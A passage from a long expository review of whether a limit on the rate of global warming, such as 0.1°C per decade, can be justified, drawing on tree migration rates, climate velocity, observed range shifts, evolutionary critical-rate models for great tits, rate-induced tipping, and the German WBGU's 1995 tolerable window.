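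The estimates for spruce vary most, because its present limit is 2,700 km from the southern refuges but only 500 km from the northern ones. Spruce covered the distance in about 7,000 years. If trees stood still during the two main cold spells, which lasted about 5,000 years in all, spruce had only 2,000 years to move, and its estimated rate from the northern refuges rises from 70 to 250 m a year. This assumption cannot be right for birch, because it leaves no time for the journey. Feurdean and colleagues prefer to assume steady movement, but they describe the results as approximate.

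At 225 km per degree, a migration speed of 60 to 260 m a year corresponds to global warming of 0.003 to 0.01°C per decade. Even the fastest trees in that range would need to migrate almost nine times as fast to keep up with a target rate of 0.1°C per decade.

The modelled speeds for this century are lower still for every tree in the table except birch, because the model includes competition from established trees and gaps between forests. Birch and pine grow quickly in open ground and begin to seed at 10 to 20 years old, while spruce usually takes at least 30 years. A forest that moves north may therefore arrive without many of its original species. Beech spreads by about a metre a year, so no practical limit on the rate of warming would be low enough for it.

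### Climate velocity

The conversion also depends on how far a species must move for each degree of warming. In its 2001 review of past climate changes, the IPCC found that ranges had typically shifted several hundred kilometres per 1°C of warming. Using 300 km per °C of local warming instead of 150 km would halve every result in the first table. The ratio of 1.5 between local and global warming is easier to support. Forster and colleagues' figures for land and ocean imply that warming over land is about 1.4 times the global average, though the far north warms considerably faster.

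Neither number is the same everywhere, so ecologists now usually calculate the required speed place by place. **Climate velocity** is the speed at which a species would have to move to stay at the same temperature. Scott Loarie and colleagues introduced the measure in 2009, dividing the local rate of warming (°C per year) by how steeply temperature changes across the landscape (°C per kilometre). According to *Comparing ecological relevance of climate velocity indices* (2026), the measure is meant to combine climate model projections over time and space, because survival depends on moving fast enough to keep up with suitable conditions.

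Climate velocity is much higher on plains than in mountains. Suppose the local climate warms by 0.4°C per decade, about 1.5 times the present global rate. On a plain where one has to travel 150 km to find a place 1°C cooler, the velocity is 6 km a year. On a mountainside that rises 100 m per kilometre, temperature falls by about 0.6°C per kilometre, and the velocity is only 67 m a year. Most of the trees in the table above could have migrated at 67 m a year after the ice age, but none could have come close to 6 km a year.

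Loarie and colleagues found a global average of 0.42 km a year for a scenario in which the world warms by about 2.8°C over this century. The average was only 0.08 km a year in the largely mountainous conifer forests of the tropics and subtropics. In flooded grasslands, which are flat, it was 1.26 km a year.

The global average of 0.42 km a year is much lower than the 6 km a year in the example of the plain, mainly because Loarie and colleagues used a map with a resolution of about 1 km. At that scale, even low hills offer cooler ground nearby. If the velocity is proportional to the rate of warming, it falls to about 0.15 km a year at 0.1°C per decade. Many trees in the pollen record moved at least that fast. The conversion based on broad temperature zones required 2.25 km a year, fifteen times as much. The scale of the map therefore strongly affects whether 0.1°C per decade appears safe for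 trees or far too fast.

The fine-scale figure is probably too optimistic for a limit meant to last for decades. The top of a 60 m hill is less than 0.4°C cooler than the bottom, so climbing it offsets about nine years of warming at the present rate over land. A species at the top must then cross lower, warmer ground to reach the next cool place. Mountains offer more room, but species can still run out of higher ground. Westman and colleagues listed species on mountain peaks among those most at risk, along with island species and others confined to small areas.

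Averages for whole regions can also mislead. Under high emissions, the Pyrenean frog *Rana pirenaica* faces a climate velocity of 7.3 km a year within Europe's network of protected areas, compared with 3.2 km a year for the Iberian lynx, according to *The Accelerating Exposure of European Protected Areas to Climate Change* (2025). The frog's figure is higher even though it lives in mountains, where velocities are usually low. Exposure to climate change was up to three times higher under high emissions than under low ones, which suggests that slower warming would help.

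*Global Warming and Terrestrial Biodiversity Decline* (Malcolm and Markham 2000), an earlier report for the conservation organisation WWF, was less encouraging about slowing down. It combined seven climate models with two vegetation models to calculate how fast the boundaries of major vegetation types would have to move if carbon dioxide doubled over 100 years. The required speed was at least 1 km a year on 17 per cent of the world's land with one vegetation model and 21 per cent with the other. In Russia the share averaged 38 per cent.

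Malcolm and Markham then spread the same change over 200 years, and the area that required such high speeds barely shrank. Halving the rate of warming halves the speed required, so for most of the affected places to stay above 1 km a year, they must have needed more than 2 km a year to begin with. A modest slowdown there would still leave the climate moving too fast for almost any tree. A rate target would do more for places where the required speed was already close to what the trees could manage.

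### Falling behind without dying out

Most tree species seem to have survived past climate changes that outpaced their migration. *Millennial-Scale Temperature Change Velocity in the Continental Northern Neotropics* (2013) estimated past climate velocities in the region at 400 to 700 m a year. It compared them with published tree migration rates of 5 m a year on densely forested Andean slopes and up to 90 m a year on flat land in North America. If trees had to keep up with the climate to survive, this gap should have caused a wave of extinctions, but North America is known to have lost only one tree species in that period.

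The likely explanation is that some trees survived in microrefugia, small places such as sheltered valleys where conditions stayed suitable after the surrounding climate had changed. Such survival is also why researchers lowered their estimates of how fast trees migrate. Trees move more slowly than the pollen suggested, but they are also harder to kill off than the conversion from migration speed to degrees per decade implies. Some populations can also adapt to warmer conditions where they are.

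This is a serious but partial objection to using migration rates as a limit on warming. Roberts and Hamann (2016) point out that a species can survive even if some of its local populations die out. A forest can lose most of its range, along with the animals that depend on it, without any of its tree species becoming extinct. The AGGG was trying to prevent that kind of damage to ecosystems. The same small refuges also may not last through continued warming. A valley that stays 2°C cooler than its surroundings gives little protection once the region has warmed by 4°C.

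### Farmland, cities and planted trees

Trees moved north after the ice age without having to cross farms, roads and cities. Even the Baltic and the Great Lakes seem to have barely slowed them. Modern barriers may slow trees more because they remove so much of the ground where seeds could grow. In a study of 80 tree species in the United States, Iverson and colleagues found that the best conditions for nearly half could move at least 100 km north. When they added migration to the model, the trees made little progress through regions where people had broken up the forest, according to the IPCC's *Climate or Environment Envelope Models*. Species already rare near the edge of their range had particular difficulty.

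Fewer trees near the edge also produce fewer seeds, so there are fewer chances of one travelling a long way. A seed that travels far has to land somewhere it can grow. Pitelka notes that new outlying populations often fail, so a species may need many attempts before one succeeds. Fragmentation reduces both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. Anyone using migration rates from the pollen record to set a modern limit should therefore lower them first, though it is hard to say by how much.

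People can also carry plants much further than wind or birds do. Chinese tallow, a tree that gardeners introduced to South Carolina in the 1700s, has since spread through the southeastern United States and turned coastal prairie into woodland. Feurdean and colleagues point out that many European trees already grow in parks beyond their natural ranges, where they could seed new forests. Foresters could plant others. Planting would help commercially valuable trees more than the thousands of other species in a forest, and it fits poorly with Article 2's requirement that ecosystems be able to adapt "naturally".

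### Observed range shifts

A chapter in Schellnhuber, Cramer and colleagues' *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (2006) describes two large reviews from 2003, each covering more than 1,400 species. In both, over 80 per cent of the changes recorded were in the direction expected from warming. These changes include earlier flowering and egg-laying as well as shifts in range, so they show that species respond to warming, but not whether they keep up with it.

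In 2011, I-Ching Chen and colleagues combined many local studies to measure how fast species were moving. The median rates were 16.9 km per decade towards the poles and 11 m per decade uphill. The average move towards the poles was generally enough to keep up with local warming. At 225 km per degree, however, 16.9 km per decade would match global warming of only about 0.08°C per decade, well below the actual rate of about 0.2°C. The real distance per degree may therefore have been shorter in the areas they studied.

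Individual species varied greatly around that average, and the sample was mostly animals, so it cannot be used to show that trees kept pace. With local warming of 0.3°C per decade and temperature falling by 6°C per kilometre of height, a species would have to climb 50 m per decade to stay at the same temperature. The median species climbed about a fifth of that, even though the distance it had to cover on a mountain was short.

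For plants, the 2013 modelling study quotes a northward shift of about 610 m a year over the past 50 years, or 6.1 km per decade. This matches the average in Camille Parmesan and Gary Yohe's 2003 review, where measurements of movement towards the poles came mainly from birds and butterflies. The figure may therefore overstate how fast plants move, especially trees. On the conversion used here, 6.1 km per decade corresponds to global warming of 0.03°C per decade.

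In 2020, Jonathan Lenoir and colleagues assembled a much larger collection, with 30,534 range shifts from more than 12,000 species. Marine species had moved towards the poles about six times as fast as land species and followed temperature more closely. On land, human activity hindered these shifts, and some species moved in the opposite direction to the temperature zones. This agrees with the forest models, in which barriers can matter as much as a species' own ability to spread. The difference between land and sea also suggests that a single global limit based on trees would poorly describe what sea life can tolerate.

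The database behind that study, BioShifts, is still the main source for such work. *Genetic Diversity Impacts Climate‐Induced Species Range Shifts* (2026) used it to compare species and had to allow for five differences in how the original researchers had measured movement, including the size of the study area, the number of periods compared, and whether the researchers had counted individuals or only recorded where a species was present. A shift can also refer to the advancing edge of a range, its centre or its retreating edge. A few pioneers can move the advancing edge quickly while most of the population stays put. A rate target based on an average across these studies would therefore mix different kinds of movement.

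The observations are nevertheless more direct evidence than pollen, because they come from a world that is warming quickly and already has farms and cities. They show that many animals can move faster than trees did after the ice age. They are less reassuring about forests, because forest plants in Europe already lag behind the recent climate.

### Modelling ecosystems at different rates of warming

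Rik Leemans and Bas Eickhout modelled what share of the world's ecosystems could adjust to a given amount of warming by 2100, rather than converting the migration speed of one species into a rate of warming. Their main paper is *Another reason for concern* (2004), and an earlier version, *Analysing changes in ecosystems for different levels of climate change* (2003), explains the method.

The study divided the land into cells of half a degree of latitude and longitude, each with its own climate and soil. A vegetation model calculated which broad type of ecosystem, such as tundra or conifer forest, would suit each cell after global warming of 1, 2 or 3°C. Where the suitable type changed, a second step accounted for the time the new vegetation would take to replace the old. Plants could disappear from a cell quickly, but new ones, especially trees, took longer to arrive.

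About 22 per cent of land vegetation would change type with 3°C of warming. In a later summary in *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change*, Arnold van Vliet and Leemans write that only half of the affected ecosystems were able to adapt with 1°C of warming by 2100, or about 0.1°C per decade, and that above that rate "most ecosystems would definitely not adapt naturally". This looks like independent support for the AGGG's limit and is probably the closest thing to a test of it.

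The result is weaker than that sentence suggests, because it applies only to ecosystems that warming would change. According to the summary, 0.5°C of warming would affect 5 per cent of land vegetation and 2°C would affect 10 per cent, so the share for 1°C should lie between the two. If half of that fails to adapt, the loss is between 2.5 and 5 per cent of the world's land vegetation, which is a large area but far less than most ecosystems.

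The lags in the model were also assumptions. Leemans and Eickhout had little evidence, except from the distant past, on how long one type of vegetation takes to replace another, and they doubted that this evidence applied to rapid warming. They therefore had the model change from the old vegetation to the new at a constant rate over a set time. Longer transition times would have lowered the share of ecosystems that could adapt. The model gives good reason to think that fewer ecosystems can adapt when warming is faster, but less reason to single out 0.1°C per decade.

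Van Vliet and Leemans thought the model was too optimistic. It divided the world into a few vegetation types, so it registered a change only where one type replaced another. Models of individual species had found harmful effects on 30 to 50 per cent of them. Van Vliet and Leemans also collected observations, mainly from the Netherlands, of how nature had already responded to global warming of about 0.5°C. Subtropical lichens had arrived and northern ones had declined. Pied flycatchers were laying their eggs seven days earlier, but the caterpillars they feed their young were appearing fourteen days earlier. Many of these changes followed unusually warm spells, which most impact models left out.

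Van Vliet and Leemans proposed limiting total warming to 1.5°C and the rate to 0.05°C per decade, half of the AGGG's figure. The observations justify concern about small amounts of warming, but they are ambiguous as evidence for a lower rate, because a lichen that quickly colonises a newly warm country has kept up with the climate. Van Vliet and Leemans answered that quick changes by a few mobile species are not reassuring, since ecosystems usually decline within years or decades and take decades to millennia to recover. The flycatcher example supports their argument, because both species responded to warming and the birds were still worse off.

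They did not show how they arrived at 0.05°C per decade. By the conversion used here, trees would have to spread about 1.1 km a year to keep up with that rate of warming, slightly more than the highest speed Pitelka gives for eastern North America and more than four times the fastest of Feurdean and colleagues' estimates from northern refuges. With the fine-scale velocities of Loarie and colleagues, trees would have to spread only about 75 m a year, which even beech managed after the ice age.

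## Models in which a critical rate exists

In some mathematical models, a population or a physical system follows a changing environment with a steady lag as long as the change stays below a **critical rate**. Above that rate, the lag grows without limit or the system changes state. Biologists use such models to work out how fast species can evolve, and climate scientists use similar ones to study ocean currents and soils. Forests fall further behind the climate the faster it warms, but the evidence on trees doesn't reveal a rate at which they suddenly fail.

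### Evolution towards a moving optimum

The evolutionary model describes a population that cannot move somewhere cooler and must adapt where it is. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande published it in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995. It tracks one measurable trait, such as the date a bird lays its first egg. At any time, one value of the trait is best for survival and breeding, and this optimum moves at a constant speed as the climate warms.

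Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that the population is well adapted at first, so selection is weak and the trait evolves more slowly than the optimum moves. As the trait lags further behind, selection strengthens and evolution speeds up, until the trait changes as fast as the optimum and the lag stays constant. The population survives if it can still replace itself at that lag. The lag reduces population growth by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the optimum's speed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the loss.

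A population that cannot replace itself shrinks, loses genetic variation and usually dies out soon afterwards. It usually fails because the optimum has moved so far ahead that even its best-adapted members do badly, and seldom because it lacked variation to begin with. For the same genetic variation, weak selection can make failure more likely, since the population has to fall further behind before selection is strong enough for it to keep pace with the optimum.

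### A critical rate for great tits

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, extended the model to give a critical rate in degrees per year. They also added plasticity, the ability of individuals to adjust without any genetic change, as when a bird lays earlier in a warm spring. Their formula is

*η*_c = (*σ*²*h*² / |*B* − *b*|) × √(2 × *r*_max × *γ* / *T*)

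where *η*_c is the critical rate and |*B* − *b*| is the difference between *B* and *b*, ignoring its sign. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity*, estimated the other quantities from a 51-year study of great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for great tits |
|---|---|---|
| *σ*²*h*² | Genetic variance of the laying date: its total variance (*σ*²) times the share that is heritable (*h*²) | 2.62 days² |
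| *B* | Shift in the best laying date per degree of warming | −5.30 days per °C |
| *b* | Shift that individual birds make through plasticity | −4.98 days per °C |
| *r*_max | Growth rate of a perfectly adapted population | 0.49 per year |
| *γ* | Strength of selection towards the best date | 0.0061 per day² |
| *T* | Generation time | 1.81 years |

The formula follows from two equations in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change* (Greenspoon and Spencer, 2021). If the birds lay *L* days away from the best date, the population grows at a rate of *r*_max − *γL*²/(2*T*). Growth therefore stops at a lag of √(2 × *r*_max × *T* / *γ*), which is about 17 days for these birds. Evolution shifts the laying date by *γ* × *σ*²*h*² × *L* each generation. At a lag of 17 days, this is 0.27 days per generation, or 0.15 days a year.

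Each degree of warming brings the birds' best breeding date forward by 5.30 days, because that date depends on the caterpillars they feed to their young. The birds advance their breeding by 4.98 days through plasticity, which leaves 0.32 days for evolution to cover. Evolution can cover at most 0.15 days a year, so the critical rate is 0.15/0.32, or 0.47°C a year, more than fifteen times the warming projected for the site under high emissions. Without plasticity, evolution would have to cover all 5.30 days, and the critical rate would fall to 0.028°C a year, just below the projected 0.030°C.

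The higher figure cannot hold for long. At 0.47°C a year, spring would be 4.7°C warmer after ten years and the best laying date 25 days earlier. The formula assumes that the birds would keep adjusting by the same number of days per degree, however warm it became. Chevin and colleagues warn that such responses probably level off in conditions a species has rarely met. The critical rate is therefore valid only within a certain range of total warming, and nobody knows exactly where that range ends.

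### Short and long lives

Long-lived species have much lower critical rates, because they have fewer generations in which to evolve and their populations grow more slowly. Across 13 bird species, Vedder and colleagues give the typical relationship as *r*_max = 0.92 × *T*^−0.92, which is about 0.06 for a bird with a generation time (*T*) of 20 years. If such a bird were otherwise like great tits, evolution could shift its laying date by at most 0.016 days a year, about a tenth of the great tits' maximum. Its critical rate would be 0.049°C a year with the great tits' plasticity and 0.003°C a year without any.

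The table gives these results per decade, with a generation time of ten years for comparison. It also includes birds whose plasticity covers half of the necessary shift. This may be common, since a British survey found that animals that eat other animals advanced their spring timing only about half as fast as species lower in the food chain.

| Generation time | Plasticity as in great tits | Half the necessary plasticity | No plasticity |
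|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 years (great tit) | 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 20 years | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

*Critical rates of local spring warming in °C per decade, calculated from the formula of Chevin and colleagues and the estimates of Vedder and colleagues.*

The highest rate in the table is about 160 times the lowest, although only the generation time, growth rate and plasticity vary. A bird with a ten-year generation and half the necessary plasticity could tolerate 0.11°C per decade, close to the AGGG's limit, but there is no reason to base a global limit on that bird. A limit set for great tits would not protect the other species, while protecting the slowest would require a limit over a hundred times stricter than great tits need.

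Real species also differ in how much genetic variation they have. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* (Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy, 2023) collected estimates for several birds. Song sparrows have a generation time of 1.0 year, an *r*_max of 0.77 and a genetic variance of 12.30, compared with 3.4 years, 0.12 and 4.52 for common gulls. If selection and sensitivity to temperature were the same for both species and neither had plasticity, the sparrows' critical rate would be about 13 times the gulls'.

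Measuring evolution in standard deviations of a trait per generation makes species easier to compare. Bürger and Lynch's work led to a rule of thumb that populations can rarely sustain more than 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimated a lower limit in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species, and only about 5 per cent survived 240,000 generations of steady change. The survivors typically evolved by 0.03 standard deviations per generation, or 0.019 after correcting for their unusually high mutation rates.

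Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain a change of no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. The great tits' 0.27 days per generation is about 5 per cent, so the two approaches roughly agree. At 3 per cent, a species with a two-year generation time needs about 67 years to change by one standard deviation, while one with a 20-year generation time needs 670. Species with the same limit per generation can therefore have very different limits per decade. Pagel and colleagues consider species with generation times above about four years especially vulnerable.

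### Uneven change and small populations

The classic model assumes that the environment changes at a constant speed forever. *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020) finds that the loss of fitness due to the lag eventually becomes infinite if the optimum keeps accelerating, and falls to zero if it keeps slowing down. A sharp critical rate therefore separates survival from extinction only when the speed is constant.

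Greenspoon and Spencer simulated change that sped up or slowed down over a fixed period. For the same average rate, both patterns caused more extinctions than steady change, because each included a burst faster than the average. Slowing change caused the most extinctions because its burst came at the beginning. When they held the maximum rate equal instead of the average, slowing change was the safest. A rate target measured over a long averaging period could therefore permit bursts that a population would not survive.

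Population size also matters, at least for organisms that reproduce asexually. In models of these organisms, all survivors descend from a few very well-adapted individuals, which a small population may lack. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of the fittest*, found that such populations collapse at slower rates of change than earlier theory had predicted. By their approximation, with the mutation size they used in some simulations, a population of up to a million loses its best-adapted type at about 83 per cent of the critical rate for an infinite population, and one of up to 10,000 does so at 68 per cent. Their simulations of sexual populations matched the older theory, so this correction doesn't apply to great tits.

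### Rates of evolution in the distant past

Another way to judge whether species can keep up with warming is to estimate how fast they adapted to new climates in the past. In 2013 Ignacio Quintero and John Wiens did this with family trees of more than 500 land vertebrate species. They compared the current climates of pairs of closely related species and divided the difference by the time since the two split. To match the warming projected for 2100, most groups would have to evolve more than 10,000 times faster than they typically had.

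*Thermal niche estimators and the capability of poor dispersal species* gives similar figures for a group of beetles that rarely spread to new areas. The temperatures at which they live changed by an average of 0.76°C per million years. The fastest increase on any branch of their family tree was 2.28°C per million years. Human-induced warming of 0.27°C per decade equals 27,000°C per million years, about 35,000 times the beetles' average.

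Much of this difference comes from comparing a million years with a decade, because rates of evolution, like rates of warming, look slower when measured over longer periods. If a species' preferred temperature wandered at random, typical rates would be about 316 times higher over a decade than over a million years (the square root of 100,000). The factor of 35,000 would then shrink to about 110. This is only a rough correction, but studies of living populations also find slower rates over longer periods. Pagel and colleagues cite a survey of 31 populations with a median change of 5.5 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. Among those followed for more than twenty generations, the median was under 2 per cent.

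Past rates also show only how much species did change, which may be far less than they could have. A species in a stable climate is under little pressure to evolve, and trees following a slowly warming climate did not need to migrate faster. In laboratory experiments, fruit flies have changed by about 20 per cent of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations, although the experimenters restored their numbers after each round of selection. Comparisons with the distant past therefore cannot be used to set a critical rate.

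### Whether wild animals are keeping up

Field studies can show whether animals are adapting fast enough now. For *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (2019), Radchuk, Reed and colleagues searched more than 10,000 abstracts and found 71 studies, nearly all of birds, that measured the climate, a trait and the strength of selection on it over the same years. Spring events such as egg-laying had moved earlier as temperatures rose, but individuals that bred even earlier still tended to have more surviving young, so on average the populations were behind the optimum. Selection had not grown stronger over time, which is what the moving-optimum model predicts for a population with a constant lag.

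Radchuk and colleagues then estimated whether the lags were small enough for the populations to survive. The lags were too large in 9 of 13 species, but only if selection towards the optimum was weak. The studies didn't report the strength of this selection, so the researchers used a range of values from other species. The result suggests that some populations may be in danger, but it isn't a count of species headed for extinction. Most of the species studied were common, though, and rarer species may be doing worse.

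Pagel and colleagues looked at 37 populations, which seem to come largely from the same studies. In 25 of them, spring events had moved earlier, typically by 2.2 per cent of a standard deviation a year. With generation times of two to four years, this is 4 to 9 per cent per generation, at or above the limit they consider sustainable. The comparison is fair only if the change is genetic, because their limit doesn't include plasticity.

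Biologists disagree about how much of the change in birds' timing is due to plasticity. Buskirk, Mulvihill and Leberman (2012), in *Phenotypic plasticity alone cannot explain climate-induced change in avian migration timing*, followed individual birds of 27 North American species as they returned in different years. Plasticity explained only 13 to 25 per cent of the trend towards earlier arrival over 46 years, although they thought their method probably underestimated it. A later review by Anne Charmantier concluded that no study had yet given direct evidence of a genetic change in birds' timing in response to the present warming. Data on the Wytham great tits support her view, since individual females adjust their laying dates to temperature about as much as the whole population does.

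This disagreement matters more for the future than for the past. A population that has kept up through plasticity may continue to do so until its plastic response levels off, and then depend on evolution, which is far slower. That change would be hard to foresee from the population's earlier record.

### Rate-induced tipping

In the evolutionary model, a population gradually loses fitness as the change gets faster. Other systems can look stable right up to the critical rate and then jump to a different state. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three causes of such jumps. Conditions may reach a level at which the old state is no longer stable, random disturbances may knock the system out of it, or conditions may change too quickly for the system to follow. They call the last of these rate-induced tipping. Their simplest example is

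d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*

Here *x* is the state of the system, *λ* is an outside condition such as temperature, and *μ* is a positive constant. If *λ* is fixed, *x* settles at −*λ* − √*μ* unless it starts at or above a threshold at −*λ* + √*μ*. Above that threshold, *x* grows without limit. The distance between the two points is 2√*μ* for every value of *λ*. No level of *λ* is therefore dangerous in itself, so a limit on its level would seem pointless.

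Now let *λ* rise at a constant rate *r*. It helps to follow *y* = *x* + *λ*, which measures the state relative to the moving conditions. The equation becomes

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − (*μ* − *r*)

As long as *r* is less than *μ*, *y* can settle at −√(*μ* − *r*) instead of −√*μ*. The system then follows the conditions with a constant lag of √*μ* − √(*μ* − *r*). With *μ* = 1, the lag is 0.29 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.68 at a rate of 0.9. The critical rate is *μ*, because when *r* is greater than *μ* the right-hand side is always positive, so *y* keeps rising and the system runs away.

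A critical rate exists because the pull back towards the stable state has a maximum. The pull grows as the system lags further behind that state, reaches *μ* at a lag of √*μ*, and then weakens as the system nears the point of no return. If *λ* rises faster than *μ*, no lag produces enough pull to keep up. A system that has already been disturbed can have a lower critical rate. With *μ* = 1, a system that starts at *y* = 0.5, three-quarters of the way from the stable state to the point of no return, can tolerate a rate of only 0.75.

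Many systems have no such maximum within their normal range. If the pull grows in proportion to the distance, a steady lag exists at every speed, and the critical rate depends on how large a lag counts as failure. In the great tit model, for example, evolution closes about 0.9 per cent of the gap each year and the largest survivable lag is 17 days, which gives the maximum rate of 0.15 days a year.

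*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) makes the same distinction formally. In the first case, a system fails to end up in the state it was following, and the critical rate is set by the system itself. In the second, it ends up there but strays too far on the way, and the critical rate depends on how far someone has chosen to let it stray. The AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade is closer to the second case, because forests that lag behind the climate may eventually catch up, and people have to judge how much damage is acceptable in the meantime.

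### How the total change alters the critical rate

In the example above, *λ* rises forever, but real warming will eventually stop, which can change the answer completely. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) uses the same equation with *μ* = 1, but lets *λ* rise along an S-shaped curve to a maximum, *λ*_max. When *λ* rises at a speed of *ρ* × *λ* × (*λ*_max − *λ*), the critical value of *ρ* is 4/[*λ*_max(*λ*_max − 2)]. The rise is fastest halfway up, so *λ* can reach a speed of at most *λ*_max/(*λ*_max − 2) without causing tipping.

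| Total rise in *λ* | Highest safe speed at the midpoint |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | no limit |
| 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.3 |
| unlimited | 1 |

A total rise of less than 2 is safe even if it happens all at once, because the point of no return is 2 units from the stable state. Larger rises need a speed limit, which becomes stricter as the total grows. In this example, a government could protect the system by limiting either the total rise to 2 or its speed to 1. It could also allow a faster rise in exchange for a smaller total.

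Exceeding the critical rate for a short time may do no harm either. If *λ* rises steadily at 1.1, which is 10 per cent above the critical rate, a system that starts in its stable state takes about nine units of time to run away. By then *λ* has risen by about 10. If the rise slows early enough, the system recovers.

More realistic models are harder to summarise in one number. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) studies a model of plants and herbivores and finds that a system can have several critical rates, so it may collapse at one rate of change but survive a faster one. Reversing the change can rescue the system, come too late, or cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two interacting populations survive when conditions change at a rate of 0.01 in the model's units, but both go extinct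 at 0.03. An earlier model of the same kind had produced only a temporary collapse.

### Ocean currents and peat soils

The best-known physical example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. In 1997 Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner simulated it with a simplified climate model. The circulation shut down permanently when carbon dioxide rose to 750 parts per million within a century, but only weakened when carbon dioxide reached that concentration more slowly. This was early evidence that limiting the final concentration might not be enough to prevent a shutdown.

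Johannes Lohmann and Peter Ditlevsen tested the idea in 2021 with a more detailed global ocean model. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic, as melting ice would, and found that a fast enough increase could cause a collapse even at an amount that would have been safe if reached slowly. They couldn't identify a clear critical rate because the model ocean varied chaotically, so small differences in its starting state could decide whether the circulation collapsed. For the real ocean, scientists may only be able to estimate how the risk of collapse grows with the speed of change.

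Peat soils can have a critical rate of warming even without a second stable state. Microbes release heat as they break peat down, and they work faster when the soil is warmer. If the air warms slowly, the heat escapes and the store of carbon shrinks gradually. If it warms quickly, the soil becomes hot while it still holds most of its carbon, and decomposition can run away. Sebastian Wieczorek and colleagues described this "compost bomb" in 2011. Their model soil has a single stable state at every air temperature, and eventually returns to it, but only after releasing a large amount of carbon. The model is highly simplified, so its critical rate can't be applied directly to the world's peatlands.

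### How precisely anyone can measure a critical rate

The critical rate for great tits is very uncertain, even though biologists know far more about these birds than anyone knows about how oceans or peat tip. The figure of 0.47°C a year depends on the gap between the shift the birds need and the shift they make, a difference estimated at 0.32 days per degree. The standard errors of the two estimates behind it are 0.56 and 0.50, both larger than the difference. If the true difference were one combined standard error higher, at 1.07 days per degree, the critical rate would be 0.14°C a year. If it were zero, the formula would give no limit.

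Other inputs add to the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues use a genetic variance of 5.96 for great tits, more than double Vedder and colleagues' figure, which alone would more than double the critical rate. They also halve the rate because selection on laying date acts only on females. The two changes happen to nearly cancel out.

Results for one population may not hold for another. A Dutch population of great tits adjusts less to temperature than the Wytham birds. Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, found that selection on its laying dates was strong in the middle third of the 1973–2016 study but later weakened. When Phillip Gienapp and colleagues had earlier applied Chevin and colleagues' formula to the Dutch birds, it implied that faster warming would help them survive. Kopp and Matuszewski report that the researchers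 regarded this as an artefact, because the spring temperature they measured was a poor guide to when the caterpillars would appear. With Bürger and Lynch's older formula, even mild warming came close to the birds' limit.

Vedder and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations with different values to allow for most of the uncertainty in their estimates. The critical rate fell below the projected warming of 0.030°C a year in only about one simulation in a thousand, but in 60 per cent of them when plasticity was removed. This is good evidence that the Wytham birds can keep up with the warming projected for this century, provided their plasticity lasts, but the rate at which they would no longer keep up remains uncertain.

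## The German tolerable window of 1995

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) set limits on both the level and the rate of warming without claiming to know any critical rate. The federal cabinet had appointed the council three years earlier, and four of its eleven members were economists. The council first decided which range of climates people and nature could bear, then worked backwards to the carbon dioxide emissions that would keep the climate within that range. The result was *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the parties to the climate convention, held in Berlin that spring.

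The council's **tolerable window** is the set of combinations of temperature and warming rate that it considered acceptable, from which one can calculate the permitted emissions. Earlier studies had mostly assumed some emissions and calculated the resulting climate. The council thought such studies could rule out bad paths but couldn't directly show what an acceptable path required. It based the temperature limit on the principle of "preservation of creation" and the rate limit on the principle of avoiding unreasonable costs.

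### The limit on temperature

Today's ecosystems developed within the range of temperatures of the recent Quaternary, the current geological period. According to the council, the global average ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm Eemian period before it. The council extended this range by half a degree at each end, which gave a window from 9.9 to 16.6°C. It put the 1995 average at 15.3°C, leaving room for another 1.3°C of warming. WBGU's *Ziele für den Klimaschutz 1997* (1997) expressed the same ceiling as 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature.

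Like the AGGG's comparison with past warming, this argument relies on natural precedent. The precedent covers only the first 1.5°C of warming, since the pre-industrial average on the same scale was 14.6°C. The last half degree is a margin. In 1995 the council explained it as a way of drawing the range generously, but its later report *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* (Graßl, Kokott and colleagues, 2003) explained it as an allowance for improved adaptive capacity. Neither explanation shows why the margin should be half a degree. Without it, the same method would have produced 1.5°C, the limit now in the Paris Agreement.

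### The limit on the rate

To set a tolerable rate of warming, the council started from economic costs. Economists thought that climate costs of 3 to 5 per cent of world product a year, continuing for many decades, would seriously disrupt society. The council took 5 per cent as the most that people could bear. For comparison, it noted that net transfers from West to East Germany were then about 5 per cent of national product a year.

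WBGU then looked for the rate of warming that would cost 5 per cent of world product. Most studies put the yearly damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1 to 2 per cent, and in WBGU's climate models a doubling meant warming of about 0.2°C per decade. The studies left out droughts, floods and storms, as well as the way climate change could worsen other problems such as soil degradation. Allowing for these omissions, WBGU considered it realistic that warming of 0.2°C per decade could cost the full 5 per cent. Its main text dates the doubling to the end of the twenty-first century and its annex to the middle, although both give roughly the same rate.

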